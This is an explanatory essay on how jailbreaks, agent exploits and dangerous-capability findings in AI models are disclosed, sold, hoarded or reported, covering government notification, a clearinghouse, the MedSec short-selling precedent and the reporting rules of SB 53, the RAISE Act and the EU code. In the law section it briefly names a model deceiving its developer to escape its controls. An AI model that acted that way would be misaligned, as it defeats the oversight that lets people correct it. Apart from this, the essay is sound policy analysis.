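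The equities process might not apply to some AI findings. Its charter was written for software and defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system. The planted sentence fits that definition well, because it exposes the user's documents. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a poison fits less well, and evidence that the model knows about poisons isn't a weakness in the system. An agency could plausibly keep the jailbreak or the evidence secret without asking the other agencies.

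There seems to be no public evidence that any government is hoarding jailbreaks or agent exploits. The closest is a disputed claim that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5. A stockpile would be secret, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Anthropic's promise and the clearinghouse

Governments may soon receive more AI findings without looking for them. When the controls on Fable 5 ended in June 2026, Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and "notify appropriate government counterparts". It also promised to share the new safeguards it builds in response with officials for testing, and to send the government its misuse reports before publishing them.

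The promise has no deadline and doesn't define "significant", though Anthropic's severity scale could supply a definition. It also doesn't specify which agencies count as appropriate. Anthropic had been working with the Commerce Department's testing centre, which evaluates models, and with national security agencies, some of which collect exploits.

If Anthropic tells officials about a jailbreak that works on its models, they can't keep it secret from Anthropic. But they could try it on other companies' models, and nothing in the promise obliges them to warn those companies. A notification that helps the government protect the public could also give some officials free attacks to use on foreign models. Anthropic could reduce this risk by telling the other developers at the same time.

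Anthropic also agreed to take part in a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which President Trump had ordered on June 2, 2026, in section 2(d) of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). According to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the order expands the coordination of vulnerability reports and the use of AI tools for defence.

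Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* explains that the order is concerned with flaws that new models may find in other software, rather than with jailbreaks. If a model finds 500 flaws in a week, somebody has to decide which vendors to tell first and help them make fixes. This work is the opposite of hoarding, but until the vendors have finished, the clearinghouse may hold a large collection of exploitable flaws that would attract thieves and be useful to intelligence agencies. Its value to the public depends on how quickly it passes flaws on and whether agencies can hold any back.

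### The fact and the recipe

An attacker can use a jailbreak or a software flaw. A dangerous-capability finding is different because it consists of two pieces of information that people can keep or sell separately. The first is the fact that a certain model can do something dangerous, such as find serious flaws in the software that controls power stations. The second is the recipe, which is the set of prompts, tools and jailbreaks that makes the model do it.

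An attacker needs the recipe to do the damage. If he knows only the fact, he may save some time choosing which model to try, but he still has to get past the safeguards and ask competent questions. So a developer can often publish the fact and keep the recipe. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos 5 when it announced the model's hacking ability but restricted access to the model.

The fact that a model has a dangerous capability can still be worth money to people who don't want to attack anything. A rival developer that learns what an unreleased model can do may change its own research plans. An investor may buy or sell shares before the news is out. The finder can demonstrate the result to an investor without revealing how to reproduce it, which partly solves the problem that describing a capability gives it away.

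The software precedent is MedSec, a small security company that found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. In 2016 it took the flaws to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling, instead of reporting them to St. Jude. A short seller sells borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less after the price falls. Muddy Waters shorted St. Jude's stock and published a report on the flaws that August. MedSec's pay depended partly on how much Muddy Waters made.

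The shares fell about 5 per cent that day. St. Jude denied the claims and sued, and researchers at the University of Michigan showed that some of the supposed evidence had a harmless explanation. But in January 2017 the American medical regulator, the FDA, confirmed that an attacker could exploit flaws in the transmitter that patients kept at home, and the manufacturer released a fix. MedSec said it had bypassed St. Jude because it expected the company to do nothing. Muddy Waters made its money even though the published report left out the details an attacker would need to copy the attack.

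A deal of this kind could easily beat a bounty. Suppose a fund bets $50 million against a company, the shares fall by 5 per cent, and the finder gets a tenth of the profit. The fund makes $2.5 million before costs and she gets $250,000, which is five times the $50,000 that OpenAI has offered for a universal biology jailbreak since July 2026. (The fund also bears the risk that the shares rise, so it would want strong evidence first.)

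Betting against an AI developer would be harder than betting against a pacemaker manufacturer. A pacemaker that strangers can control is clearly defective, but some investors may take a model's dangerous hacking ability as a sign that the model is good. It might be safer to bet against the company whose software the model can break.

MedSec's approach also leads to publication, because the short seller profits only after other investors hear the news. The vendor learns of the problem late, when everyone else does. A rival who bought the finding would want to keep it secret, which would be worse for the public. No such sale seems to be on record, and a tester who made the finding while working for the developer would presumably break her contract by selling it.

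### What developers know first

A developer usually doesn't need to buy findings about dangerous capabilities in its own models, because it tests the models before anyone else can use them and has records of what customers do with them. If such a finding goes unreported, the most likely reason is that the developer made it and told nobody outside the company.

An AI developer that finds a dangerous capability in its model has commercial reasons to wait before announcing it. An announcement might delay a release while a competitor goes ahead, frighten customers, or lead a government to intervene. If a model brings in $20 million a day, a 19-day suspension like that of Fable 5 would cost $380 million, so a 1 per cent chance of one is an expected loss of $3.8 million. But a frightening capability can also be good advertising, as the announcement of Mythos 5 may have been. Developers therefore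 have the most reason to keep quiet about abilities that are embarrassing and don't help to sell the product.

OpenAI was late in notifying Australia of a breach in June 2026 that involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The case shows that a government can't count on a developer to tell it promptly about something that affects its citizens. It doesn't show that OpenAI has hidden what its models can do, because the late report was about an incident and not a capability test. A late report of a test result would be harder to detect, because a test may leave traces only on the developer's computers, while a breach leaves them on somebody else's.

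### What the law makes developers report

Three sets of rules limit this freedom. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which closely resembles it, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it also binds companies that don't sign.

| Rule | Incidents a developer must report | To whom | How fast | What falls outside |
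|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Most test results and jailbreaks that have hurt nobody |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Much the same, and academic research at universities |
| EU code | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Jailbreaks and test results that have led to no serious incident |

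The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include injury or death after someone steals a model's parameters or the developer loses control of the model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. If a tester shows that a model can guide a beginner through growing a pathogen, that finding fits none of these categories because nobody has yet grown the pathogen.

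Other duties cover capability findings. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new leading model. They must also send summaries of the risks from using their models internally to the state every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The law excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form. Before publishing, developers may remove trade secrets and details that would threaten security.

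The EU code goes further on this point. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, with its test results and their reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. They must update the report if they learn something that seriously undermines those reasons. A newly discovered ability to help make a weapon would often require an update, even if nobody had used it. But the duty to report starts only when a company releases the model on the European market, so it can know about the model's abilities for months before it has to send the report.

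All of this depends on the developer's own account of its tests, so its employees matter a good deal. SB 53 protects staff who assess these risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public. It also requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical incidents from the public. Outsiders have no duty to use that channel, and none of the three rules requires them to report a jailbreak to anyone.

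The penalties also differ greatly. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than the $3.8 million that our developer expected to lose by reporting. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. Even a 1 per cent chance of paying that is an expected loss of $6 million, which would outweigh the commercial reason for not reporting.
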